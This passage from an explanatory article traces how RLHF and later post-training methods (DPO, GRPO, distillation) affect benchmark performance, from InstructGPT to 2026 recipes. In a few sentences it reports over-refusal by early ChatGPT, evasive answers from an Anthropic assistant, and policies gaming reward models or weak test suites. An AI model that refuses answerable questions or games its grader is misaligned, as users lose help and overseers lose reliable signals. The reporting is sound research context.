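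Even without reinforcement learning, the supervised model had a tax of 5 points on translation and HellaSwag and 12 on zero-shot DROP. Subtracting the SFT scores from the PPO scores does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because PPO started from separate supervised models that were trained more briefly, and the paper gives no benchmark scores for those.

### A lost ability or a different way of answering

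Zero-shot DROP seems to be the clearest case where adding pretraining text failed to reverse the loss from PPO. GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO lowered that to 13.1, and the pretraining text raised it only to 15.2.

The few-shot results suggest that much of this loss did not reflect lost ability. The supervised model lost 12 points zero-shot but did slightly better than GPT-3 when the prompt contained four more passages with questions and answers. Four examples show the model what an answer should look like, but they are unlikely to restore a skill that training has erased from the parameters.

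This matters because DROP uses the F1 score, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the expected one and penalizes extra words. For example, one question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that wrote "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" would be right, but only three of its twelve words match, so it would score 40 out of 100. Labelers rewarded answers that a customer would find helpful, and a customer might well prefer the full sentence. If InstructGPT learned to answer that way, part of its zero-shot tax is a penalty for answering in full sentences.

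This can't explain everything, because the PPO model lost 18 points on SQuADv2 even with worked examples in the prompt. Either it had lost some ability, or the behavior it learned in training was strong enough to override the examples.

The alignment tax seems to depend on how a test collects its answers. On SQuADv2, DROP, QuAC, WSC and translation, where the model writes an answer, PPO's few-shot tax ranged from 7 to 18 points. On HellaSwag, RTE and SST, where the test program compares the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of options, the results ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 10. PPO changed what the model wrote much more than it damaged the model's ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

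### Two attempted repairs

The KL penalty is meant to keep a model from changing much, which is the simplest way to stop it from losing abilities. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model without mixing in pretraining text and tried a range of KL coefficients up to 2.0, 100 times the usual 0.02. They used the original GPT-3 as the reference model instead of the supervised model.

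Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, even at the highest setting, and the reward on validation prompts, which the training was meant to raise, dropped a lot. Using the supervised starting model as the reference gave similar results.

The likely reason is that training calculates the penalty only on the policy's own answers to customers' prompts, which are mostly requests for writing and ideas. The policy can therefore stay close to GPT-3 when writing an advertisement and still drift far from it when translating a French sentence. It uses the same parameters for both tasks, so an update that improves the advertisement can also change the translation.

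The second repair, the pretraining text in PPO-ptx, covers a much wider range of tasks. A broad sample of the web contains questions about passages, translated sentences and much else, so the training objective directly penalizes the policy for getting worse at predicting them. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, setting the pretraining coefficient γ to 20 or more brought SQuADv2 and DROP back to GPT-3's level. The validation reward fell somewhat as γ rose, but labelers' ratings hardly depended on the exact value of γ. Ouyang and colleagues chose 27.8, which seemed to work at all three sizes.

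They picked that value partly by looking at SQuADv2 and DROP, so the good final SQuADv2 scores are weaker evidence than they look. HellaSwag and translation, which they did not use for tuning, are a fairer check. HellaSwag scores recovered completely and surpassed GPT-3's, while translation recovered about three quarters of its few-shot loss.

Mixing in pretraining data doubled the training time, which is a tax in Christiano's sense even though no benchmark measures it. It also seems to have brought back some of GPT-3's faults. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the automatic judge rated 52 percent of the small PPO model's answers as true and informative, but only 29 percent of the small PPO-ptx model's. The untuned GPT-3 of that size got 19 percent. At 175 billion parameters the drop was smaller, from 75 percent to 69. The automatic judge exaggerated the gains from training,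 so the exact figures are somewhat unreliable, but a drop is plausible because web text repeats many misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues warned that pretraining data containing undesirable behavior could make that behavior more likely, and suggested filtering out toxic text or adding synthetic instructions.

The repair also weakened with longer training. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model for 512,000 episodes instead of 256,000, with three random seeds. Early in training, the model scored higher than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2, but both scores later fell slightly below GPT-3's. The pretraining text had slowed the loss without stopping it, so the alignment tax was low partly because training ended in time. Ending it then was an easy choice because doubling the episodes had not improved the answers, but the choice would have been harder if the model had kept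 getting more helpful.

Ouyang and colleagues called the results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". The few-shot scores support that claim for this recipe and length of training. They acknowledged that losses remained on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation, and that these needed more work.

### A tax without any training

A few months earlier, Askell and colleagues had looked for a tax in a much gentler method. They began each request with a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations between a person and an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning, and the team tried it on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

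A prompt that long takes up most of the text these models can read at once, which was 8,192 tokens. Askell and colleagues therefore also developed context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is text from a large collection, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model being trained. The loss is zero when p_θ without the prompt gives the same probabilities as p₀ with it.

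Context distillation differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context predicts 64 next, and context distillation trains a model to predict 64 without the list. Fine-tuning on the list teaches a model only that such lists are common. The fine-tuned model does not start by predicting 64, although it quickly picks up the pattern once a text begins counting.

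To measure the tax, Askell and colleagues gave the models two programming tests, HumanEval and a version of QuixBugs, with and without the prompt. In HumanEval, a model writes short Python functions and a program checks whether they work. Askell and colleagues had adapted QuixBugs into a similar exercise. All the models had first had extra training on Python code. The smaller ones did significantly worse with the prompt, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better.

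The prompt changes no parameters, so the small models cannot have lost the ability to program. Askell and colleagues presumed that the prompt confused them. A large model can infer from the 14 conversations that a competent assistant is speaking and write code to match, but the same several thousand words mostly distract a small model. A model can therefore score low after alignment without having lost the ability, which the few-shot DROP results also suggest.

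On Lambada, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, both the prompt and context distillation imposed a small tax that was about the same at every model size. But changes in the test's formatting moved the scores far more than the prompt did, so a tax of a point or two on one benchmark may reflect how the questions were formatted.

Askell and colleagues wrote that more intensive alignment methods might still carry an alignment tax for large models, and their next experiment used such a method.

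### Anthropic's alignment bonus

In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to be both helpful and harmless, including by politely refusing harmful requests. This was a harder test of the alignment tax than InstructGPT because it included a kind of alignment that some users would not want.

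Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, which offered two responses at each step. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any task they liked and picked the better response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior, such as planning a bank robbery or using toxic language, and picked the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They trained preference models, their name for reward models, on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train assistants to score well with the preference models. In another version of the method, they updated the preference models and the assistants about once a week, and crowdworkers talked to the newest assistants.

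They then compared the trained models with the originals on seven tests:

- MMLU, exam questions in many subjects
- ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions
- OpenBookQA, which also covers elementary science
- HellaSwag
- Lambada
- TriviaQA

Small models scored lower on a wide variety of tests after alignment training, a decline that Bai and colleagues called a severe alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got an "alignment bonus" instead. Their average zero-shot score rose, and their few-shot average stayed the same. TriviaQA was the only test on which the large models did not improve. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises a large model's capabilities.

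The bonus appeared in zero-shot tests and vanished in few-shot tests, so it probably came from the models' tendency to answer the question rather than from new knowledge. Worked examples in the prompt give a model without RLHF the same help. A user who types only a question still benefits from the training.

Bai and colleagues also applied RLHF to models already finetuned on code. The training conversations were in ordinary language, yet the models improved on HumanEval, presumably because they followed instructions better. Separately, the team trained preference models on a mixture of their own data and OpenAI's summarization comparisons. These models judged each kind of text as well as models trained on that kind alone. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without alignment training.

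Benchmarks like these could not show the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. A science exam, for example, contains no requests that a model should refuse, so none of the seven tests would have detected a model that had become too cautious. A preference model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true, because a refusal is often the safest response but the least helpful. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, and larger preference models were less sensitive to the proportions of the two.

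### Why the two laboratories may have got different results

Bai and colleagues thought model size was an important part of the answer. Earlier research had found that larger models learn more efficiently from fine-tuning and lose less of what they learned before it. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues warned that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

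OpenAI's figures don't fit well with the explanation that size alone protects a model from the alignment tax. Its largest model was more than three times the size of Anthropic's and had the largest drop in scores. PPO without pretraining text lowered the average few-shot score on the eight tests by 3.7 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 5.1 at 6 billion and 7.0 at 175 billion. The average zero-shot drop was about zero at the two smaller sizes and 6.4 points at the largest.

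OpenAI may have trained its largest model less well than the smaller ones. It had the resources to try only two learning rates at that size, and PPO was more sensitive to the learning rate when pretraining text was not mixed into training. The reward model may also have contributed. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, while Anthropic trained preference models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones were more robust when policies were optimized against them.

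The two recipes also began differently. OpenAI's labelers wrote answers for GPT-3 to imitate, and the supervised model in the table had already lost points on several tests. Anthropic skipped this stage and used context distillation to make its models act like assistants, then went straight to reinforcement learning. Context distillation might also account for some of the tax on Anthropic's small models, since a similar prompt had made small models worse at programming before any training on human preferences.

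The choice of tests may explain more than any of this. Five of Anthropic's seven tests are multiple choice, and OpenAI's PPO models also did fairly well when choosing among options. OpenAI's heavy losses came on tests where the model writes the answer. The exception in Anthropic's results, TriviaQA, also offers no options. Lambada requires the model to supply a word too, but Anthropic's large models improved on it. HellaSwag is the only one of the seven tests that OpenAI also used, and both Anthropic's large models and the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT improved on it. Neither laboratory reported results on all four of French translation, SQuADv2, MMLU and TriviaQA, so their papers can't show whether Anthropic had avoided the tax or had mostly tested for it where it was low.

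## 2022 to 2026: the recipe in products, and the parts that were replaced

OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its API in January 2022. In a footnote to the announcement, it wrote that the deployed models had learned from the same human feedback as those in the paper, through a "similar but slightly different training method".

OpenAI trained a later model, text-davinci-002, very differently from the RLHF recipe. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, it used supervised fine-tuning on people's demonstrations and on highly scored answers from its own models. OpenAI's index of models for researchers gives the required score as seven out of seven. Labelers still rated answers, but only to decide which ones the next model would imitate. Many outside researchers did not know this and spent months attributing the model's odd habits to RLHF.

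text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, introduced PPO. Scale, which had supplied the human feedback for it, compared it with text-davinci-002 on labeling 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the PPO model got 87.2 percent right and the older model 91.6 percent, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the PPO model's accuracy was more than 30 percent higher than the older model's. Anthropic had found something similar in its own models, where RLHF raised zero-shot scores and did not change few-shot scores. The PPO model also wrote longer one-sentence summaries, averaging 42 words compared with 23 for text-davinci-002.

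### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT two days after text-davinci-003. OpenAI (2022) described its training as the InstructGPT method with slightly different data collection. It started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. For the comparisons, it took one of the chatbot's messages to a trainer, sampled several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It then fine-tuned the model with PPO and repeated the process several times.

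OpenAI acknowledged the faults this left. Trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, which helped make the chatbot verbose. Training it to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer. Demonstrations were also a problem, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, but trainers wrote answers from their own knowledge. During reinforcement learning there was "no source of truth", since the reward reflected only what trainers liked.

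Developers have since changed nearly every part of the recipe, sometimes to fix one of these faults and sometimes just to save labor or computing.

### Labels from a model

Human labels for harmfulness were among the first parts of the recipe to be replaced. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without them. The same group at Anthropic had found that its earlier assistant often dodged sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Instead of collecting new human labels to fix this, they wrote 16 short principles, which they admitted were chosen in an ad hoc way, and a few examples of how to apply them.

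The supervised stage began with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then instructed it to point out what was harmful in its answer, following a randomly chosen principle, and to rewrite the answer. The new version advised against the idea as an invasion of privacy. The model did this four times in a row for each of 182,831 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers together with ordinary helpful ones. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, asking directly for a rewrite worked about as well.

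In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model received the conversation, one of the principles, and the answers as options A and B, and chose between them. One principle was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues took the probabilities the second model gave to "A" and "B" and rescaled them to sum to 1. If A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.2, the label was 0.75 in favor of A. They trained the preference model to predict these labels, which led to much better results than rounding each label to 0 or 1.

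The preference model trained on 182,831 of these comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43 percent of the comparisons. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than ones trained on human feedback, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison favored the new method, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, while the labelers whose choices had trained the older assistants were not. The result is good evidence that a model can apply a written standard well enough to replace human labels, but weaker evidence that it judges harm better than people do.

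Changing the labeler did not fix over-optimization either. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh about harmful requests, or told the people who made them "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The summaries from OpenAI's 2020 policy had similarly become formulaic.

### Llama 2 and a million comparisons

Meta instead collected far more human labels. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons. InstructGPT's rankings may have given nearly as many pairs, but from far fewer prompts. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two answers. The researchers picked this format because it gave them more varied prompts. They spent their money on comparisons partly because, in a check of 180 examples, the supervised model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written.

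Annotators also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The reward model's loss used this as a margin m:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m )

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 with no margin, as in InstructGPT. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.69, the same as for equal scores with no margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The margin is larger for clear preferences than for near ties.

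Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 80.7 percent of choices where one answer was significantly better, 54.7 percent of the near ties, and 63.2 percent overall. The overall figure is not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 72.4 percent, because Ouyang and colleagues had dropped ties from their data, while Meta's annotators always had to choose.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because one model had trouble learning both. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, are helpful but unsafe. During PPO, the reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the answer's safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta collected new comparisons every week on answers from its latest models, which kept the reward models from falling behind the policy the way Christiano and colleagues' reward model had in Pong.

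Through the fourth of five versions, Meta used rejection sampling instead of PPO. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. They trained the smaller models on the large model's selected answers too, instead of on their own. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 in a similar way, but with human labelers selecting the answers instead of a reward model. Rejection sampling doesn't require PPO's value function, advantages or clipping. But every answer in a round comes from the same fixed policy, whereas PPO updates the policy after each batch and samples the next batch from the updated policy.

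With rejection sampling, the third version of the model learned only from the second version's answers, and it got worse at writing rhyming lines. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data largely solved the problem, though *Llama 2* gives no figures. For the last step, the researchers trained the rejection-sampled model with PPO, using the same batch size, minibatch size and clip threshold as InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the largest model's answers to ChatGPT's on 36 percent of prompts and called 31.5 percent ties, so the two were about level. None of those prompts involved coding or reasoning.

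### Preference training without a reward model

PPO was still the most awkward part to run because it keeps four models in memory and the policy has to generate text throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The derivation starts from the InstructGPT objective without the pretraining term. For a prompt x, the policy π should maximize the average over its own answers of

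r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π_ref is the frozen supervised model. Now define a policy that multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β):

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β D_KL( π ‖ π* )

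The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. This alone is of little practical use, because computing π* requires a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible.

But the definition of π* also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

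The model of paired comparisons uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Suppose β is 0.1. The preferred answer's log ratio has risen to 4, which makes it about 55 times as probable as before, and the rejected answer's has fallen to −6. The difference of 10, multiplied by β, is 1, so the policy in effect predicts a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the first answer. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. As with a reward model, the size of the update is proportional to the probability assigned to the wrong choice. When Rafailov and colleagues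 left out this weighting, the policy could degenerate.

They tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time.

The PPO side of this comparison may have been weak. Stiennon and colleagues' PPO model of about the same size had won 70 percent of comparisons against the same kind of summaries, and Huang and colleagues later reached nearly 80 percent. The judges differed each time, so the percentages are not exactly comparable. In a test on dialogue, though, Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform an untuned one, which suggests a problem with that model more than with PPO itself.

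DPO's derivation guarantees only that it has the same ideal solution as RLHF with PPO, if the model of paired comparisons is right. With limited data, the two methods can produce different policies. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, usually written by another model, and never on answers its own policy writes during training. It also cannot use unlabeled prompts, which were all that InstructGPT's PPO stage needed.

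### Better data against a better algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods using the same starting model and the same preference data. The starting model was Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had already had supervised fine-tuning. Its average score over 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories, was 56.8 at the start.

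| Preference data | Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO | PPO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteers comparing chatbots | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | Votes on a question-and-answer site | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Synthetic | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO did better on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Replacing the worst dataset with the best added 6.3 points under either algorithm. All the datasets had 60,908 comparisons except Chatbot Arena, which had about a third as many, so dataset size does not explain most of the difference in scores.

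Changing the labels affected results even when the answers stayed the same. UltraFeedback has an overall score for each answer and separate scores for particular qualities. In the DPO tests, choosing the preferred answer by the average of the separate scores gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 when using the overall score. That 0.7-point gain matched PPO's average advantage and required no extra training.

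"Better" data here means better for these benchmarks. Training on Chatbot Arena data with DPO improved instruction following by more than 6 points but lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, apparently because the volunteers preferred more toxic answers. PPO's average safety gain of 2.3 points over DPO comes entirely from this dataset, where PPO lowered the score less. Its coding gains appeared across more datasets. On truthfulness, PPO was 2.5 points worse than DPO on average, although it was better with UltraFeedback.

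The factuality score stayed within a point of its starting value for every dataset. That fits OpenAI's view that training like InstructGPT's brings out what a model already knows.

Ivison and colleagues also tried to improve PPO's reward model and prompts. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Adding unlabeled mathematics and coding prompts did not help overall. When they repeated the prompt experiment with a newer 8-billion-parameter model, the average fell to 58.9, below the 61.3 it had before any preference training. A developer with a fixed budget would probably have done well to spend it on preference data first, use DPO, and try PPO if there was money left.

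### Rewards that a program can check

DPO and PPO both depend on somebody's opinion of an answer, whether the somebody is a labeler or a model. For some tasks no opinion is necessary. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the result directly:

r(x, y) = 1 if the answer passes the check, and 0 otherwise

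Verifiable rewards provide the source of truth that OpenAI lacked when it trained ChatGPT, but only for tasks where a check exists. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) dates their arrival in the standard recipe to 2024 and names Tülu 3, the successor of the model Ivison and colleagues had used. Tülu 3 kept supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and added a third stage with verifiable rewards for mathematics and for instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

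A check is harder to exploit than a reward model. Garbled text like the 2020 summaries cannot pass a check on the final answer to an equation. But a check can be incomplete, so code may pass every test in a weak test suite and still fail in use.

Automatic checks also made it easier to drop PPO's value function. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has the policy write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i is

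A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a right solution gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. The update then uses PPO's clipped ratio. If all eight solutions are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

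InstructGPT needed a value function to estimate the typical reward for a prompt. GRPO measures this directly, which removes the need for a large network to serve as the value function. But GRPO doesn't try to work out which tokens deserved the credit, so when a solution makes three false starts before reaching the right answer, the false starts get full credit too.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made this kind of training the center of the recipe. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, sets out its stages. DeepSeek first applied GRPO to a base model with no supervised fine-tuning at all. The result, R1-Zero, served to seed reasoning behavior, the habit of working through a problem in writing before answering. R1 itself then went through four stages:

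1. supervised fine-tuning on reasoning
2. reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks
3. supervised fine-tuning on answers chosen by rejection sampling
4. a final round of reinforcement learning

R1-Zero departs most from InstructGPT, which needed labelers' demonstrations before reinforcement learning could begin. The third stage, however, is the method Meta had used for Llama 2.

Lambert reports that current training relies heavily on language models to grade stories, advertisements and other work that cannot be checked automatically. This extends the idea of Constitutional AI well beyond harmlessness, but it also brings back the risk that a policy can learn to score well with its grader without producing better responses.

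### Specialists merged into one model

Meta had split its reward model in two because helpfulness and safety conflicted. In 2026 several developers split the policy instead. Lambert describes a procedure that the Chinese company Xiaomi introduced with its model MiMo-V2-Flash. Developers first give one model a general foundation of supervised fine-tuning and reasoning. They then copy it and train each copy as a specialist in one domain, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Finally, they train a single student model to match all the specialists, a stage called multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

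Distillation in general means training one model to imitate another. The simplest way is to have the teacher write answers and fine-tune the student on them, but the student then has the usual weakness of imitation, that it never learns to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer, and the teacher supplies a probability for each token the student chose. The reward for a token is

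log( π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_student(y_t | x, y_<t) )

The student receives a reward for every token, and that reward is lower when the teacher assigns the token a lower probability than the student does. This helps the student learn where an answer went wrong, whereas a verifiable reward gives only one number for the whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long.

The formula is InstructGPT's KL penalty with a different reference model. It pulls the student towards a better model instead of keeping it near its starting point, and it can be the only training objective. According to Lambert, DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use the procedure.

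### What is left of the 2022 recipe

Supervised fine-tuning still comes early in most recipes, but it now uses full written-out reasoning. It also overlaps with a stage of pretraining on the best web text and more written-out reasoning. Lambert thinks it is unclear whether anyone still has a true base model, one with almost no ability to reason step by step.

Comparison data is also still used, and Lambert counts preference training as one of three main methods in current post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards. A reward model or a language model acting as judge scores new answers, and developers then choose between DPO, PPO and rejection sampling. The loss for a pair of answers has changed less than any of the systems built around it. Llama 2 added only a margin, and DPO changed only where the score comes from.

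PPO is now one option among several, though one of the alternatives, GRPO, kept PPO's clipped objective. The practice of training a policy on its own answers has spread from PPO to rejection sampling, GRPO and distillation. Reinforcement learning has grown from a small final adjustment into a stage that, according to Lambert, now uses more compute than pretraining on balance.

OpenAI ran a fixed sequence of three stages more or less once for InstructGPT, but developers no longer train models this way. OpenAI already repeated the sequence several times for ChatGPT, and Llama 2's training went through five versions. The 2026 procedure runs much of the old recipe separately for each specialist model, and the final model then learns from those specialists.

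## 2023 to 2026: why tuning causes losses, and how large they are now

DPO, GRPO and other newer methods still adjust the parameters that hold what a model learned in pretraining, so they can weaken old abilities just as PPO did. Researchers have long called this problem catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a second task gets worse at the first. OpenAI's remedy, mixing pretraining text into PPO, was expensive, and many developers who tune an open model can't use it because the model's pretraining data is not public.

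### Averaging the old model with the new

A cheaper remedy needs no old data and almost no computing. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, took a model's parameters before RLHF, θ₀, and after it, θ, and averaged them one by one:

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

If a parameter was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 after it, an α of 0.2 gives 0.52. An α of 0 gives the old model and an α of 1 gives the new one, so a developer can try many compromises between them after a single training run.

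Lin and colleagues worked mainly with OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on conversations, then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with repeated rounds of rejection sampling, each using new answers from the current model. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

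The change from θ₀ to θ raised the reward but also caused the losses, so averaging, which keeps only part of that change, reduces both. Every other remedy the researchers tried had the same effect, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the parameters, and training only a small set of added parameters. But for a given reward, averaging preserved more of the old abilities than nearly all the others.

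Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the two models rely on partly different features of the text. If a task can use both sets, the averaged model fails less often, because different features seldom fail together. Averaging should help most in the early layers, which handle basics that every task needs, such as word meanings. When they averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, both reward and benchmark scores rose. They then developed a version that chooses a separate α for each third of the network.

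Lin and colleagues applied this version, with an average α of 0.2, to Zephyr-7B-β, an open model trained with DPO. Its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its French translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1 to 9.3 percent. On a second model, the win rate rose only from 11.3 to 11.5 percent. As the formula is written, an α of 0.2 undoes four fifths of the change from preference training, so it is surprising that the win rates did not fall. The gains in reading comprehension and translation are small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledged that averaging does not eliminate the tax.

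They also tested OpenAI's remedy of mixing pretraining data into RLHF, which was possible because OpenLLaMA's pretraining data is public. They added about 400 million tokens of it, four times as much as the RLHF data. This worked better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The sample was only 0.03 percent of the pretraining data and probably contained little text relevant to some abilities. Pretraining text had also restored reading comprehension better than translation in InstructGPT.

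### Reinforcement learning that forgets little

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model will forget. They trained copies of an open 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, which already followed instructions, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which stronger models had written for mathematics and chemistry. Others learned by GRPO, with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty.

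The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at the same accuracy on the new task. They measured forgetting on six general benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and HumanEval. Reinforcement learning left these scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. When the new task was mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in the general scores.

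On the chemistry questions, supervised models with 7 and 14 billion parameters faced the same trade-off as the one with 3 billion. This is some evidence against Bai and colleagues' view that larger models lose less, though it comes from one task and a narrow range of sizes.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

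E[ D_KL( π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

A developer can calculate this during training without testing the model's earlier abilities. In a toy experiment, a curve fitted to it accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). For the language models, R² was 0.71.

The toy model was a small network that had learned to recognize pictures of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It answered the second task by naming a digit, and any even digit was correct for an even image, as any odd digit was for an odd one. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothes. In one supervised version, the examples labeled every even image 0 and every odd image 1, which is correct but arbitrary. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct digit, so the network could keep more of its old answers.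 Measures of how far the parameters had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

A small example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to its starting point. Suppose a model gives correct solution A with probability 0.3, correct solution B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning samples from the model and reinforces the correct answers. Ideally it ends with A at 0.75 and B at 0.25, the same ratio as before. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, of all policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest divergence from the starting model, when the divergence is averaged over the trained model's answers, as in the KL penalty. Here the divergence is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. If the examples for supervised fine-tuning all happen to use B, training pushes the model towards B alone. That policy is also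 always correct, but its divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3.

If this account is correct, supervised fine-tuning should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning when its examples are close to what the model would have written anyway. In the toy experiment, training on the closest possible set of correct labels caused even less forgetting.

A further experiment tested whether learning from wrong answers protects against forgetting. A model trained only on its own right answers, sampled afresh throughout training, forgot about as little as one trained with GRPO. A method that used both right and wrong answers from other sources caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The protection therefore came from on-policy data, meaning text that the model itself generates as it trains.

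### A second experiment with a weaker correlation

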